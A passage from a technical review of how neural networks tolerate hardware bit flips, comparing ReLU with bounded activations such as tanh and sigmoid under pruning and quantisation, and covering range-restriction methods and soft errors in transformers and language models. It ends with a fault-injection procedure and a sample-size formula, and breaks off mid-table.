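The 100% increase for ReLU adds only a few instructions, because ReLU itself takes so few. On a reprogrammable chip, the sigmoid check lengthened the calculation from 7 clock cycles to 9, an increase of 29%, although the paper's abstract gives about 20%.

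These checks cover only the calculation between x and y. If a faulty weight has already made x wrong, the program computes the correct tanh of the wrong number and the check passes. It also passes if a bit in the stored output flips afterwards. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore recommend combining the checks with separate protection for the weights.

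## Does a bounded activation still help in pruned and integer networks, and what does it cost?

Before engineers put a neural network on a small chip, they usually compress it. Pruning removes the parts that contribute least to the output, and quantisation replaces 32-bit floating-point weights with small integers. Integers can't hold the enormous values that ruin ReLU networks, so a bounded activation function may have less damage to prevent. In 2025, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tested bounded functions on a network that labels every pixel of a road scene, and the functions still reduced errors after both steps. However, they lowered accuracy and slowed training, and one of them made the network far too slow for driving.

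### A road-scene network before and after compression

The network is a U-Net with 31 million parameters. It shrinks an image through a series of layers and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts from early layers to late ones. The researchers trained separate versions with ReLU, sigmoid and hard sigmoid. They did not test tanh, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

They flipped one bit at a time, with up to 1,550 flips in each set of parameters (one layer's weights, for example), and counted the pixels whose label changed. These are the mean error rates over all sets and bit positions:

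| | ReLU | Sigmoid | Hard sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit floating point | 4.21% | 2.55% | 2.30% |
| Pruned, 32-bit floating point | 6.16% | 2.87% | 3.36% |
| Pruned, integer | 0.76% | 0.14% | 0.24% |

ReLU's error rate was 1.7 times sigmoid's in the original networks and 5.4 times sigmoid's in the integer networks. But the difference between the two rates shrank from 1.7 percentage points to 0.6, because quantisation removed most of the errors in all three networks.

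### Pruning

The researchers removed whole channels in two rounds, retraining after each, and allowed a loss of at most 1.5 points of accuracy. The ReLU network tolerated the most pruning:

| | ReLU | Sigmoid | Hard sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in operations | 75% | 52% | 70% |
| Parameters left | 0.32 million | 1.38 million | 1.47 million |
| Rise in mean error rate | 46% | 13% | 46% |

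Pruning removed similar shares of the operations in the ReLU and hard-sigmoid networks, and their error rates rose by the same proportion. Hard sigmoid was therefore about as useful after pruning as before. Sigmoid's advantage over ReLU grew, but probably because pruning removed fewer of the sigmoid network's operations.

*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024), an earlier analysis of the ReLU version, explains why pruning makes a flip more dangerous. The weights in the deepest layers were so small that the effect of even a hugely enlarged parameter could fade before it reached the output. Pruning removed many irrelevant weights, so a random flip was more likely to hit one that mattered.

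Pruning also removed channels in which ReLU would have blocked a spike. Batch normalisation ends by adding a learned shift, and if this shift is negative, a spike in it only makes ReLU output zero. In one layer, 43 of 256 shifts were positive before pruning and 40 of 76 were positive afterwards, so unless retraining changed many signs, nearly all of the 180 removed channels had negative shifts.

In all three networks, pruning increased the share of parameters with a magnitude between 1 and 2, which a flip of the top exponent bit turns into NaN. In the ReLU network, the share rose from 8.1% to 12.7%. No activation function in the study can repair a NaN, but engineers can remove many of the parameters at risk by folding batch normalisation into the layer before it. If the layer computes w · x + b, and batch normalisation then subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation s, multiplies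 by a scale γ and adds a shift β, a single layer with these parameters gives the same result:

w′ = (γ/s) × w

b′ = (γ/s) × (b - μ) + β

Folding eliminated the most sensitive parameters in the ReLU network, the scales near 1. It also made the biases larger. In the first layer, all 32 biases were between -1 and 1 before folding, but only 15 were afterwards, and errors from flips in biases increased.

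A smaller network also has fewer bits for radiation to hit. At the same fault rate per bit, the pruned sigmoid network would receive 4.3 times as many flips as the pruned ReLU network. Each flip does a little under half as much damage on average, so the total damage would be about twice as large. In integer form, total damage would be about 20% lower for the sigmoid network than for the ReLU network, but about 45% higher for the hard-sigmoid network. These estimates are rough, because the published averages seem to count a set of six biases as much as a layer with thousands of weights. But they suggest that ReLU's greater tolerance of pruning can cancel much of the benefit of a bounded function.

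Whether pruning makes a network more or less robust depends on how researchers compare networks. Bacellar and colleagues compared networks that used the same amount of memory, and found that those with at least 90% of their weights removed were consistently more robust than dense ones. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, the faults set weights to zero, so they couldn't create abnormally large weights. With 40% of the remaining weights stuck at zero, mean accuracy was 70% in unpruned networks, 94% in networks with 40% of their weights pruned, and 72% in those with 80% pruned. The five unpruned runs had a standard deviation of 31 points, so these averages don't establish a trend.

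### Integer weights

In the integer networks, only the biases remained sensitive. The software stored weights in 8 bits and biases in 32. It summed each neuron's weighted inputs and bias, then rescaled the total to 8 bits. Flipping the top bit of a weight changes one weighted input by at most 128 × 255 = 32,640 steps, while flipping bit 30 of a bias changes the total by 2^30, about a billion steps.

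The neuron's output still has to fit into 8 bits. Integer software normally replaces any larger result with the largest 8-bit value, so even ReLU has an upper limit. *PocketNN* (2022) describes a library for training and running networks entirely in integers. The library uses an 8-bit ReLU instead of the ordinary one to prevent overflow.

This limit must allow for the largest activation the designer expects, so it may be several times a typical output. A sigmoid output can't exceed 1, which may explain why the bounded functions kept their advantage. When flips caused errors, they changed an average of 28.2% of pixels with ReLU, 10.9% with hard sigmoid and 7.8% with sigmoid. Dividing the overall means by these figures suggests that flips caused errors in about 2.7%, 2.2% and 1.8% of the tested positions, respectively. The bounded functions therefore helped mainly by making the errors smaller.

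Other evidence confirms that integers alone protect ReLU networks well. Hong and colleagues, for example, found no vulnerable parameters in an 8-bit LeNet5. In *The Weight of a Bit*, researchers aimed an electromagnetic pulse at a memory chip holding weights from image classifiers of types that normally use ReLU. One pulse corrupted between 6% and 7.5% of the bits on average, depending on the number format. In the 32-bit floating-point networks, about 1.3% of the weights became NaN and accuracy fell almost to chance. An 8-bit VGG-11 stayed around 70% accurate, about the same as without faults. The chip could hold only about 3% of that network at a time, which may also have helped.

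*SPINE* (2026) examined how bit flips accumulate in quantised networks on microcontrollers. It found that packing small weights tightly in memory made the networks less resilient, because it removed unused padding bits, where a flip does no harm.

### Why did sigmoid do worse in the last layer?

The sigmoid network was more vulnerable than the ReLU network to flips in the biases of its last layer. As mentioned earlier, the expected error from flipping the top exponent bit of one of these biases was 67% with sigmoid and 37% with ReLU. The values of the biases show why:

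| Class | Share of pixels | Bias, ReLU | Bias, sigmoid | Bias, hard sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 45% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Road markings | 4% | -0.03 | 0.09 | -0.00 |
| Vegetation | 27% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Sky | 7% | -0.17 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Other | 16% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

(The shares are those the ReLU network predicts, and the class names assume that the biases follow the order in which the researchers list the classes. A sixth bias belongs to a class that the networks never predict.)

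If the bias for sky is positive, a spike makes the network label every pixel as sky, so about 93% of the labels are wrong, whereas if the bias is negative, a spike changes only the 7% of pixels that were sky. The ReLU network had negative biases for the two rarest classes, where the sign makes the most difference.

All five of these biases were positive in the sigmoid network, the worst possible combination. Each flip changes every pixel outside the chosen class. The class shares add up to 1, so the five error rates add up to 5 - 1 = 4. The average over six biases, counting the unused class as harmless, is 4/6, or 67%, whatever the class frequencies. If all five biases were negative, the error rates would add up to 1, and the average would be 17%.

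It is doubtful that the unused class can be counted as harmless in the sigmoid network, where its bias is -7.83. The top exponent bit of that bias is already 1, so flipping it shrinks the bias almost to zero, and the network might then predict the unused class. This could be one reason the measured error was 70%, although the researchers attribute the difference to random sampling.

The signs of the other biases look like an accident of training, since many of the values are close to zero. Subtracting 0.4 from all six biases in the sigmoid network would make all five biases in the table negative without changing the fault-free labels, because every class score would fall equally. The expected error would then fall to 17%.

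Quantisation did not solve this problem. With 32-bit integer biases, flipping any bit from 17 to 30 had the full effect in the ReLU network, as did flipping any bit from 19 to 30 in the sigmoid and hard sigmoid networks, so more bits were dangerous than in floating point. The integer networks' measured error rates were 38% for ReLU, 62% for sigmoid and 52% for hard sigmoid. Storing biases in 8 bits would make such large jumps impossible. The researchers did this on the actual chip, which changed accuracy by less than 0.08 points, but they injected faults only into the software version with 32-bit biases.

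### What the bounded functions cost

The researchers measure accuracy with intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by their combined area. Weighted IoU gives more weight to rare classes.

| | ReLU | Sigmoid | Hard sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training passes through the data | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Global IoU, original network | 94.7% | 93.3% | 92.0% |
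| Weighted IoU, original network | 88.5% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Global IoU, 8-bit network on the chip | 94.5% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Weighted IoU, 8-bit network on the chip | 88.4% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Images per second | 22.68 | 0.59 | 19.83 |
| Energy per image | 0.29 J | 9.73 J | 0.35 J |

Some of the less common classes lost the most accuracy. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues report in their 2024 paper on the same networks that the IoU for sky on the chip was 92.5% with ReLU, 82.8% with sigmoid and 82.1% with hard sigmoid.

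This loss affects every image, while the protection helps only after a fault. In the integer networks, sigmoid reduced the share of mislabeled pixels by an average of 0.6% of pixels per flip, but it lowered weighted IoU by 7 points even without a fault. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but average performance alone would hardly justify using sigmoid. It makes more sense if the main concern is a rare fault that mislabels a large part of the scene.

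The sigmoid network was slow because the chip's accelerator can't compute a curved function, so a general-purpose processor had to do it. Tanh would probably have the same problem. Hard sigmoid consists of straight lines, so the accelerator can compute it directly. The hard-sigmoid network needed 23% more operations than the ReLU network because the researchers had pruned it less, yet it processed only 13% fewer images per second. Hard sigmoid itself therefore seems to have hardly slowed the network. HardTanh, also made of straight lines, would be the natural substitute for tanh on such a chip.

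Curved functions also complicate quantisation. The researchers rescaled the weights of neighbouring layers to suit the integer format, but this technique requires an activation function made of straight lines. The sigmoid network lost a lot of accuracy and needed further tuning. Integer arithmetic has no easy way to compute e^x, as *PocketNN* points out, so software has to approximate tanh. It also has to rescale tanh's output, because the only integers from -1 to 1 are -1, 0 and 1.

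Approximating tanh with a small circuit can lower accuracy, particularly on harder tasks. *Design Space Exploration of Neural Network Activation Function Circuits* trained networks with exact tanh and then replaced it with such a circuit. Accuracy fell by 0.05 points on handwritten digits, 2 points on small photographs, and 7.8 points on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Retraining the networks afterwards might have recovered some of the loss, but the paper did not do this.

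Bounded activation functions can also restrict what a network can represent. Ma and Bloom note that networks that predict quantities rely on the size of their activations as well as the pattern, so limiting the size can damage these networks.

### Why bounded functions are harder to train

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues attribute ReLU's faster training to its simplicity. A simpler function needs less computation in each pass through the data, but that doesn't explain why the other two networks needed five times as many passes. A more likely reason is the vanishing gradient, which they associate with sigmoid in their analysis of the ReLU network.

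During training, the computer multiplies the gradients that adjust the weights by the slope of the activation function at every layer. Sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so ten layers can shrink a gradient to less than a millionth of its original size unless large weights compensate. The early layers then learn very slowly. Hard sigmoid has a slope of 1/6 between -3 and 3 and zero outside that range, where no gradient passes through.

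Tanh is steeper near zero, so it suffers less from this problem while pre-activations are small. But five tanh neurons in a row with pre-activations of 2 would shrink the gradient to about two millionths of its original size, because the flat part of a bounded function blocks gradients as well as spikes. ReLU's slope is 1 for every positive input.

Two features of the U-Net reduce the problem. Batch normalisation keeps most pre-activations near the steep part of the sigmoid curve, and the shortcuts give gradients a shorter route to the early layers. A deep network without these features might be even harder to train with sigmoid.

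### Sigmoid and tanh in very small networks

Tanh's bounded output does not always give it a clear advantage when faults can't make weights very large. Ren (2024) tested two networks in *Exploring fault injection attacks against embedded neural networks*, each with two hidden layers of ten neurons. One identified spinal disorders and had 170 weights, and the other classified breast tumours and had 410. Ren stored each weight in fixed point, with a sign bit, three integer bits and eight fraction bits.

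To compare activation functions, Ren flipped the first fraction bit of each weight in turn, which changes the weight by 0.5, and recorded the lowest accuracy. Ren averaged the results over ten trials with different random seeds. In the spinal network, accuracy fell with tanh and ReLU, and fell most with no activation function. With sigmoid, accuracy did not visibly change in the spinal network and fell by less than 0.002 in the tumour network.

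The difference between sigmoid and tanh is consistent with their slopes near zero. Suppose the faulty weight has an input of 1 and all correct pre-activations are zero. An error of 0.5 in the weight then changes a ReLU output by 0.5, a tanh output by 0.46 and a sigmoid output by 0.12. If the next weight is 0.5, the error after the second hidden layer is 0.25 with ReLU, 0.23 with tanh and only 0.015 with sigmoid. Tanh performs almost like ReLU here because the error is too small to reach the flat part of tanh.

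But sigmoid shrinks the useful signal too. A network can compensate with larger weights, but nearly all the weights in Ren's networks were between -1 and 1. The sigmoid networks may therefore have responded only weakly to their inputs and given many patients the same answer. That could explain both their apparent robustness and why, as Ren reports, they were less accurate than the others even without faults. In the spinal data, 210 of the 310 patients have a disorder, so a network that always predicts a disorder is right 68% of the time, and a small fault won't change its answer.

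Ren also left out flips in the integer bits, where tanh should help most, because no weight in these two networks was as large as 1. Those bits can still flip in real memory, and turning on the highest one would change a weight by 4, enough to push a tanh neuron well into the flat part of its curve.

Ren's results are weak evidence about larger networks. The lowest accuracy over all flips is a poor measure of the effect of a typical random flip, and a single weight can matter a great deal in a network with so few neurons. Ren found that the lowest accuracy rose as the first hidden layer widened, so part of the damage came from the networks' small size.

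## Can ReLU be given the same protection without switching to tanh?

Switching a network to tanh or sigmoid means retraining it, and in the road-scene networks the bounded functions also lowered accuracy. Engineers can instead keep a trained ReLU network and give each ReLU an upper limit. This method, called range restriction, barely lowers accuracy if the limit is well chosen, and it can prevent most of the damage from a single fault. It works less well when hundreds of weights are faulty at once.

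### Capping and zeroing

Range restriction takes three steps:

1. Run the trained network on clean data and record the largest output of each ReLU layer.
2. Use this maximum, or a somewhat lower value, as the layer's threshold T.
3. Whenever the network runs, replace any activation above T, either with T (capping) or with zero (zeroing).

Chen and colleagues recorded the maximum using 20% of the training images, which took about an hour for VGG16, their largest network. When they ran VGG16 on 50,000 new images, normal values exceeded the thresholds in only five cases.

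Capping and zeroing both turn 10^37 into an ordinary number, but they leave different errors. Take the earlier example, in which the faulty neuron feeds neurons A and B with weights of 0.1 and -0.1, and suppose that T is 4:

| | Correct | Plain ReLU | Capped at 4 | Zeroed above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the faulty neuron | 0.378 | 2.7 × 10^37 | 4 | 0 |
| Pre-activation of A | 0.438 | 2.7 × 10^36 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
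| Pre-activation of B | 0.362 | -2.7 × 10^36 | 0 | 0.4 |

Zeroing works much better than capping here. If the correct activation is a, capping leaves an error of T - a and zeroing leaves an error of a, so zeroing is better whenever a is less than half of T. Most activations are, because T is close to the largest value the layer produces. With zeroing, a spiked weight switches off its neuron, as already happens with ReLU when the spike is negative.

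Zeroing is riskier than capping when a large value is genuine. If a healthy neuron outputs 4.2, capping it at 4 changes it by 0.2, while zeroing changes it by 4.2. Chen and colleagues tried zeroing in VGG16 and got wrong answers for three out of five inputs. The five inputs were probably the five images whose normal values exceeded a threshold, in which case zeroing would cause errors on only 3 images in 50,000. They also tried replacing out-of-range values with random ones between 0 and T, which left the overall accuracy unchanged.

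### One threshold per layer

In *FT-ClipAct*, Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019) zeroed activations above a threshold in versions of AlexNet and VGG-16 that sort small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10). With random bits flipped in the stored weights at a rate of 5 × 10^-7 per bit, they report improvements of 18.19% for AlexNet and 69.49% for VGG-16.

These figures are percentage points. AlexNet was 69.36% accurate with the thresholds and 51.16% without them, a difference of 18.2 points but a relative gain of 36%. The paper doesn't give both accuracies for VGG-16, but its figure is also consistent with percentage points. A standard VGG-16 of this kind has about 14.7 million parameters, so in 32-bit floating point an average of 7.4 top exponent bits should flip. If half of these flips ruin the network's accuracy, the unprotected network's mean accuracy should be about 12%. Adding 69.49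 points gives 81%, just below the fault-free 82.8%.

The improvement is even larger in the worst trials. At 5 × 10^-8, the worst of 50 runs with the unprotected AlexNet was 13.66% accurate, while the worst run with thresholds stayed close to the fault-free accuracy of 72.8%.

Hoang and colleagues searched for the best threshold for each layer while injecting faults. They tested four evenly spaced values from zero to the layer's recorded maximum, kept the interval around the best one, and repeated the search within it. The best threshold was always below the maximum. A lower threshold catches errors that a higher one lets through, such as a flip that raises an activation from 0.4 to 3. If the threshold is too low, it also removes genuine signals, and accuracy collapses even without faults. Replacing ReLU with ReLU6 in trained ImageNet networks in 2019 had this effect.

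Chen and colleagues' method, Ranger, caps activations at the recorded maximum. It also applies a ReLU's cap to later steps that don't enlarge the ReLU's values, such as pooling. In the earlier example of a faulty pooling step, if the ReLU before the pooling has a cap of 10, the next convolution receives 10 instead of 1,026.

With one flipped bit per run in a computed value, the caps reduced the share of faults that caused a wrong answer in six image classifiers from 14.92% to 0.44%. Accuracy without faults didn't fall in any of the networks, and the caps added only about 0.5% more operations. With two to five flips per run, the share of wrong answers fell from 47.55% to 0.87% in the two classifiers tested.

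They also lowered the caps in a network that steers a car, using percentiles of the recorded activations instead of the maximum:

| Cap | Average steering error without faults | Root-mean-square error without faults |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2.65° | 6.07° |
| 99.9th percentile | 2.88° | 8.57° |
| 99th percentile | 4.08° | 12.37° |
| 98th percentile | 4.88° | 13.94° |

Lowering the cap from the maximum to the 99.9th percentile reduced the share of faults that changed the steering angle by more than 120° from 2.23% to 0.27%. It also raised the root-mean-square error by 41%, although Chen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal. This measure gives extra weight to large errors, so the tighter cap probably made steering much worse in a small number of frames. The tighter cap is therefore a poor choice for a car, because faults are rare and every frame matters.

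### One threshold per neuron

A layer's maximum may come from a single neuron. If T is 4 because one neuron sometimes reaches 4, a fault can raise another neuron that normally never exceeds 0.5 to eight times its usual maximum without triggering the limit. *FitAct* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) found that the maximum varied widely between neurons in the second layer of VGG16, so it gave each neuron its own threshold λ and adjusted these thresholds by training.

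Training needs a smooth function, because a sudden drop to zero at λ gives no usable gradient for adjusting λ. Their replacement for ReLU is equivalent to

max(0, x / (1 + e^(k(x - λ))))

where a larger k makes the drop steeper. (The paper prints the formula in a form that works only if k is negative.) With λ = 2 and k = 10, an input of 1 gives almost exactly 1, while an input of 3 gives about 0.0001.

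The training starts with each threshold λ at its neuron's recorded maximum and keeps the weights fixed. It minimises the network's usual error plus a penalty proportional to the mean of λ². The penalty pushes every threshold down, but the usual error rises when a threshold starts to remove useful signals. For ResNet50, another image classifier, this training took 21 minutes, compared with 340 minutes for the original training. The new function made the networks 5% to 11% slower.

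At a fault rate of 3 × 10^-6, the accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| No faults, ordinary ReLU | 95.03% | 93.57% |
| Faults, one threshold per neuron | 84.81% | 90.28% |
| Faults, one threshold per layer, zeroing | 52.47% | 61.63% |

The third row shows Hoang and colleagues' method. Ranger gave almost no protection at this rate. Ghavami and colleagues attribute this to capping, because the capped value is still large and spreads through the network.

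Ranger's poor result here is consistent with its success in Chen and colleagues' tests, because the faults were very different. Ghavami and colleagues stored weights in 32-bit fixed point with 15 integer bits, and flipping any of those bits changes a weight by at least 1. In a VGG16 with 14.7 million parameters, a per-bit fault rate of 3 × 10^-6 would flip about 660 integer bits. In floating point, the same rate would flip only about 44 top exponent bits. Many of the fixed-point errors are also moderate, so the resulting activation can stay below the layer's threshold. A tight threshold therefore helps more than it would against spikes of 10^37.

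### Training with the limit in place

A network that trains with a limit can learn to keep useful activations below it. Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, trained a 44-layer image classifier with ReLU6. They corrupted the outputs of its convolutions in patterns that earlier researchers had observed when exposing graphics processors to radiation. Then they added two further changes, one at a time. The table shows how many points of accuracy the faults removed:

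| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 18.2 | 16.38 |
| ReLU6 | 10.6 | 13.55 |
| ReLU6, with faults during training | 9.35 | 11.76 |
| As above, with ReLU6 before normalisation | 5.92 | 7.7 |

Training with ReLU6 helped, but these faults corrupt whole lines or blocks of values, and a block of values capped at six can still cause a wrong prediction. Moving ReLU6 ahead of batch normalisation reduced the accuracy loss further. Cavagnero and colleagues explain that otherwise, faults during training distort the averages that the normalisation layer learns. With all three changes, fault-free accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.23% to 91.31%.

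### Applying tanh to the weights

The methods so far limit a spike after the faulty weight has multiplied its input. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh limit the weight itself in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations*. As described earlier, the memory holds a number v, and the network uses tanh(v) as the weight. A neuron therefore computes

activation function(tanh(v) × input + bias)

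Tanh has to be applied after the flip. If the programmer stored tanh(v) instead of v, a flip could still produce 10^37.

To use a weight of 0.15625, the network stores v = 0.1575. Flipping its top exponent bit makes v about 5.4 × 10^37, and the weight becomes 1. With an input of 0.5 and 0.3 from the neuron's other inputs, the pre-activation changes from 0.378 to 0.8. The neuron still responds to its other inputs, whereas in an ordinary tanh network the faulty weight would be so large that their effect would be negligible. The method also protects the weights of the last layer. It doesn't protect biases, and the paper's equations put faults only in the weights. If v is between 1 and 2 in magnitude, a fault can still turn it into NaN, and the weight then becomes NaN too.

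The researchers adapted an already trained ResNet18 to tanh weights with five more passes through the ImageNet photographs. At p = 10^-5, its accuracy was:

| Stored format | Ordinary weights, no faults | Ordinary weights, faults | tanh weights, no faults | tanh weights, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 69.76% | 0.10% | 70.33% | 67.26% |
| 16-bit floating point | 69.75% | 0.10% | 70.31% | 67.48% |
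| 8-bit fixed point | 66.87% | 48.04% | 67.05% | 62.58% |

Random guessing among 1,000 categories would give an accuracy of 0.10%. Softsign, v / (1 + |v|), is also bounded by -1 and 1 and can be used instead of tanh. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network with faults was 38.6% accurate with ordinary weights, 89.3% with tanh and 90.6% with softsign.

At p = 10^-4, ResNet18 lost more than half its accuracy even with tanh weights. At that rate, about 1,200 of its 11.7 million weights would have a flipped top exponent bit. Each of those weights becomes 1 or -1, which is still far larger than a typical weight.

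Protecting the top exponent bit directly may work better, since it is 0 in every weight below 2 in magnitude. In *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) found only two weights outside this range in four standard image classifiers. Software could therefore set the bit to 0 whenever it reads a weight, provided the few large weights are capped below 2 or stored separately. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh assumed that this bit was free of faults, multiplied each layer's weights by a constant that brought the largest just below 2, and divided by the same constant after reading. With this scaling, a ResNet18 with ordinary ReLU in 32-bit floating point was still 53.3% accurate at p = 10^-3, ten times the rate at which the tanh version failed.

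### Activations and normalisation in transformers

Most language models, and many newer image models, are transformers. They process a text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers. Their usual activation functions are

- GELU(x) = x × Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x
- SiLU(x) = x × sigmoid(x)

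GELU and SiLU return roughly their input when it is large and positive and roughly zero when it is large and negative, so they let positive spikes through and suppress negative ones, much as ReLU does. Many language models also multiply the SiLU output by a second set of weighted sums that has no activation function, so a spike in that set can pass through whether it is positive or negative.

Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which limit spikes. However, when a spike is very large, a common type called RMSNorm also erases the rest of the token's information. It divides each number in the token's list by the list's root mean square. Suppose the list has 4,096 numbers of ordinary size and a fault changes one of them to 10^10. The root mean square becomes 10^10 / 64, so the faulty number comes out as 64 and all the others as almost zero. If the spike is above about 10^19, its square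 overflows in 32-bit arithmetic and every number may become zero.

The loss can persist because a transformer adds each layer's output to a running total for the token. A spike in that total stays there and reaches the next normalisation layer too.

Tanh can replace these layers. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) introduces Dynamic Tanh:

DyT(x) = γ × tanh(αx) + β

where α, β and γ are learned. It treats each number separately, so a spike can't shrink its neighbours. Leaving out γ and β, and with α = 0.5, the same fault has these effects:

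| | Faulty number, 10^10 | Healthy number, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 64 | almost 0 (normally about 1) |
| Dynamic Tanh | 1 | 0.46, as without the fault |

This should help most when a fault corrupts only one number in the running total. If the spike occurs inside a block's hidden layer, it passes through GELU or SiLU, and the next set of weights spreads it to every number in the running total. Dynamic Tanh then turns them all into 1 or -1. The paper replaces only the normalisation layers and keeps the usual activation functions, so this weakness remains. A flip that makes α enormous would be serious too, because it would reduce the whole layer to the signs of its inputs.

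Transformers can use bounded functions without losing accuracy. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) uses another S-shaped curve, erf(αx + s), which outperformed Dynamic Tanh and two standard kinds of normalisation in tasks ranging from image recognition to modelling DNA. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm and proposes a related function that affects outliers more as normalisation does. Neither paper is about hardware faults, and it is unclear whether this similarity to normalisation would help under them, because normalisation lets an outlier suppress all the other values.

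### Bit flips in language models

Large language models can fail at very low fault rates. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the weights of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics and programming problems. When the faults were in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, or in the feed-forward layers, the wrong answers changed from faulty reasoning to meaningless text as p rose from 10^-10 to 10^-8. The table that converts words into numbers was much more robust.

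These rates match the earlier count of top exponent bits. A model with 7 billion weights would average 0.7 flips in those bits at a rate of 10^-10 and 70 at 10^-8. Wen and colleagues list 10^-10 to 10^-8 as typical of on-chip memory at normal voltage, so the range is realistic for unprotected hardware.

*RangeGuard* found that two Llama models could be much more fragile than ResNet-50 at the same bit error rate, and suggested that attention and the running totals help outliers spread. Size must explain part of the difference, because the larger Llama model has 8 billion parameters, about 300 times as many as ResNet-50, and so receives about 300 times as many flips.

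Single flips look much milder on average. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected one flip per run into three language models that used 16-bit floating point. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about 4 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 points on mathematics and programming. But a random flip has only a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit, so a small average loss can include a few complete failures. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that accuracy can make these models appear resilient when a closer look at their output shows that they are not.

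Huang and colleagues found that faults in the last three or four blocks of layers did the most harm. They say this is because activation functions and the running totals correct errors from earlier blocks. Within the last block, the step that compresses the feed-forward layer's long list of numbers back to the normal length was the most sensitive. They argue that compression concentrates errors. The step's position may also matter, because it is the last calculation in the block and almost nothing after it can limit an error.

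Range restriction can reduce silent errors but can't prevent crashes. Some faults crash the program instead of passing wrong numbers to an activation function. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injected faults into GPU instructions, with 500 runs for each bit position. Flips in bits 16 to 28 caused crashes or other detected failures in 17% to 33% of runs, and silent errors in about 1% or less. Bits 30 and 31 were the most sensitive.

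### Range restriction in transformers

An early attempt, *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (2023), set limits for image models from the smallest and largest GELU outputs recorded on sample images. It combined these limits with checksums that detect errors in matrix multiplications.

*FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts range restriction to text generation. It sets its limits from the values that occur while the model produces its first token, so it needs no separate profiling run. Across seven language models, it reduced silent errors by 92.92% and increased running time by 3.42% on average. This is close to Ranger's success with image classifiers, so the basic idea also works for transformers.

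Setting limits from the first token works better against brief faults in computed values than against corrupted weights. If a weight is already faulty when generation begins, the limits could be set wide enough to allow the spike it causes. A brief fault during the first token could also distort the limits, and Huang and colleagues found that this stage was especially sensitive to faults in computed values.

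A single limit per layer is also a problem in large language models, where a few positions in the activation vectors often hold values far larger than the rest, even without faults. A limit high enough to preserve these values is very loose for all the others. Ghavami and colleagues found the same problem with individual neurons in VGG16.

No published study appears to compare activation functions in transformers under hardware faults. Bacellar and colleagues tested ReLU against tanh, sigmoid and step functions only in small networks, and the language-model studies kept each model's original activation function. No study appears to have injected faults into a transformer with Dynamic Tanh either, so its possible advantage over normalisation remains a prediction from the arithmetic.

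## How should a comparison of activation functions under faults be run?

A fair comparison would change only the activation function. This is difficult, because a network trained with tanh ends up with different weights from one trained with ReLU, and the weights affect how much damage a fault does. The road-scene networks also differed in training time, pruning and fault-free accuracy. Researchers can remove some of these differences and measure the rest.

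### The procedure

1. Train several networks with each activation function, using the same architecture and data but different random seeds. Tune the learning rate and starting weights separately for each function, because settings that suit ReLU may not suit tanh.
2. Fix the fault model: the number format, which bits can flip, how many flip in each trial, and whether they are in weights, biases, normalisation parameters or activations.
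3. Run each network without faults, and save its answers and a copy of its parameters.
4. Choose a fault position at random, inject the fault and run the test images.
5. Record the accuracy, the number of changed answers, and any NaN or infinity.
6. Restore the saved parameters and return to step 4. Otherwise faults pile up, and later trials test a more damaged network.

Ruospo and colleagues used essentially this loop for stuck bits. Debnath and colleagues give a good example of step 2 by stating the fault rate per number, testing weights and activations separately, and excluding deliberate attacks.

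Injecting thousands of bit flips into a single network shows only how that network responds. In the road-scene study, ReLU did better than sigmoid in the last layer because of the signs of a few biases, apparently by accident of training. Training several networks per activation function would show how often such accidents happen. Repeating the injections at new random positions in the same network would not, because it measures only how much the result varies with where the faults land.

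Researchers also have to divide their computing time between injecting more faults and testing each fault on more images. Ruospo and colleagues tested each fault in their digit network on only 37 images so that they could inject more faults. With so few images, a fault that changes 1% of answers has a 69% chance of going unnoticed.

### How many faults to inject

A standard formula gives the number of faults to sample:

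n = N / (1 + e² × (N - 1) / (t² × p × (1 - p)))

- n is the number of faults to inject.
- N is the number of possible faults, such as the number of parameters times the bits in each.
- e is the margin of error.
- t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%.
- p is the assumed probability that a fault causes a failure. It is not the bit error rate, which has the same symbol elsewhere.

Since nobody knows the failure probability in advance, researchers usually set p to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 2.5% and a large N, n approaches

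1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.025² ≈ 1,537

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues chose this margin and injected up to 1,550 faults per layer. The sample hardly grows with the size of the network:

| Possible single-bit flips | N | n for a 2.5% margin | n for a 1% margin |
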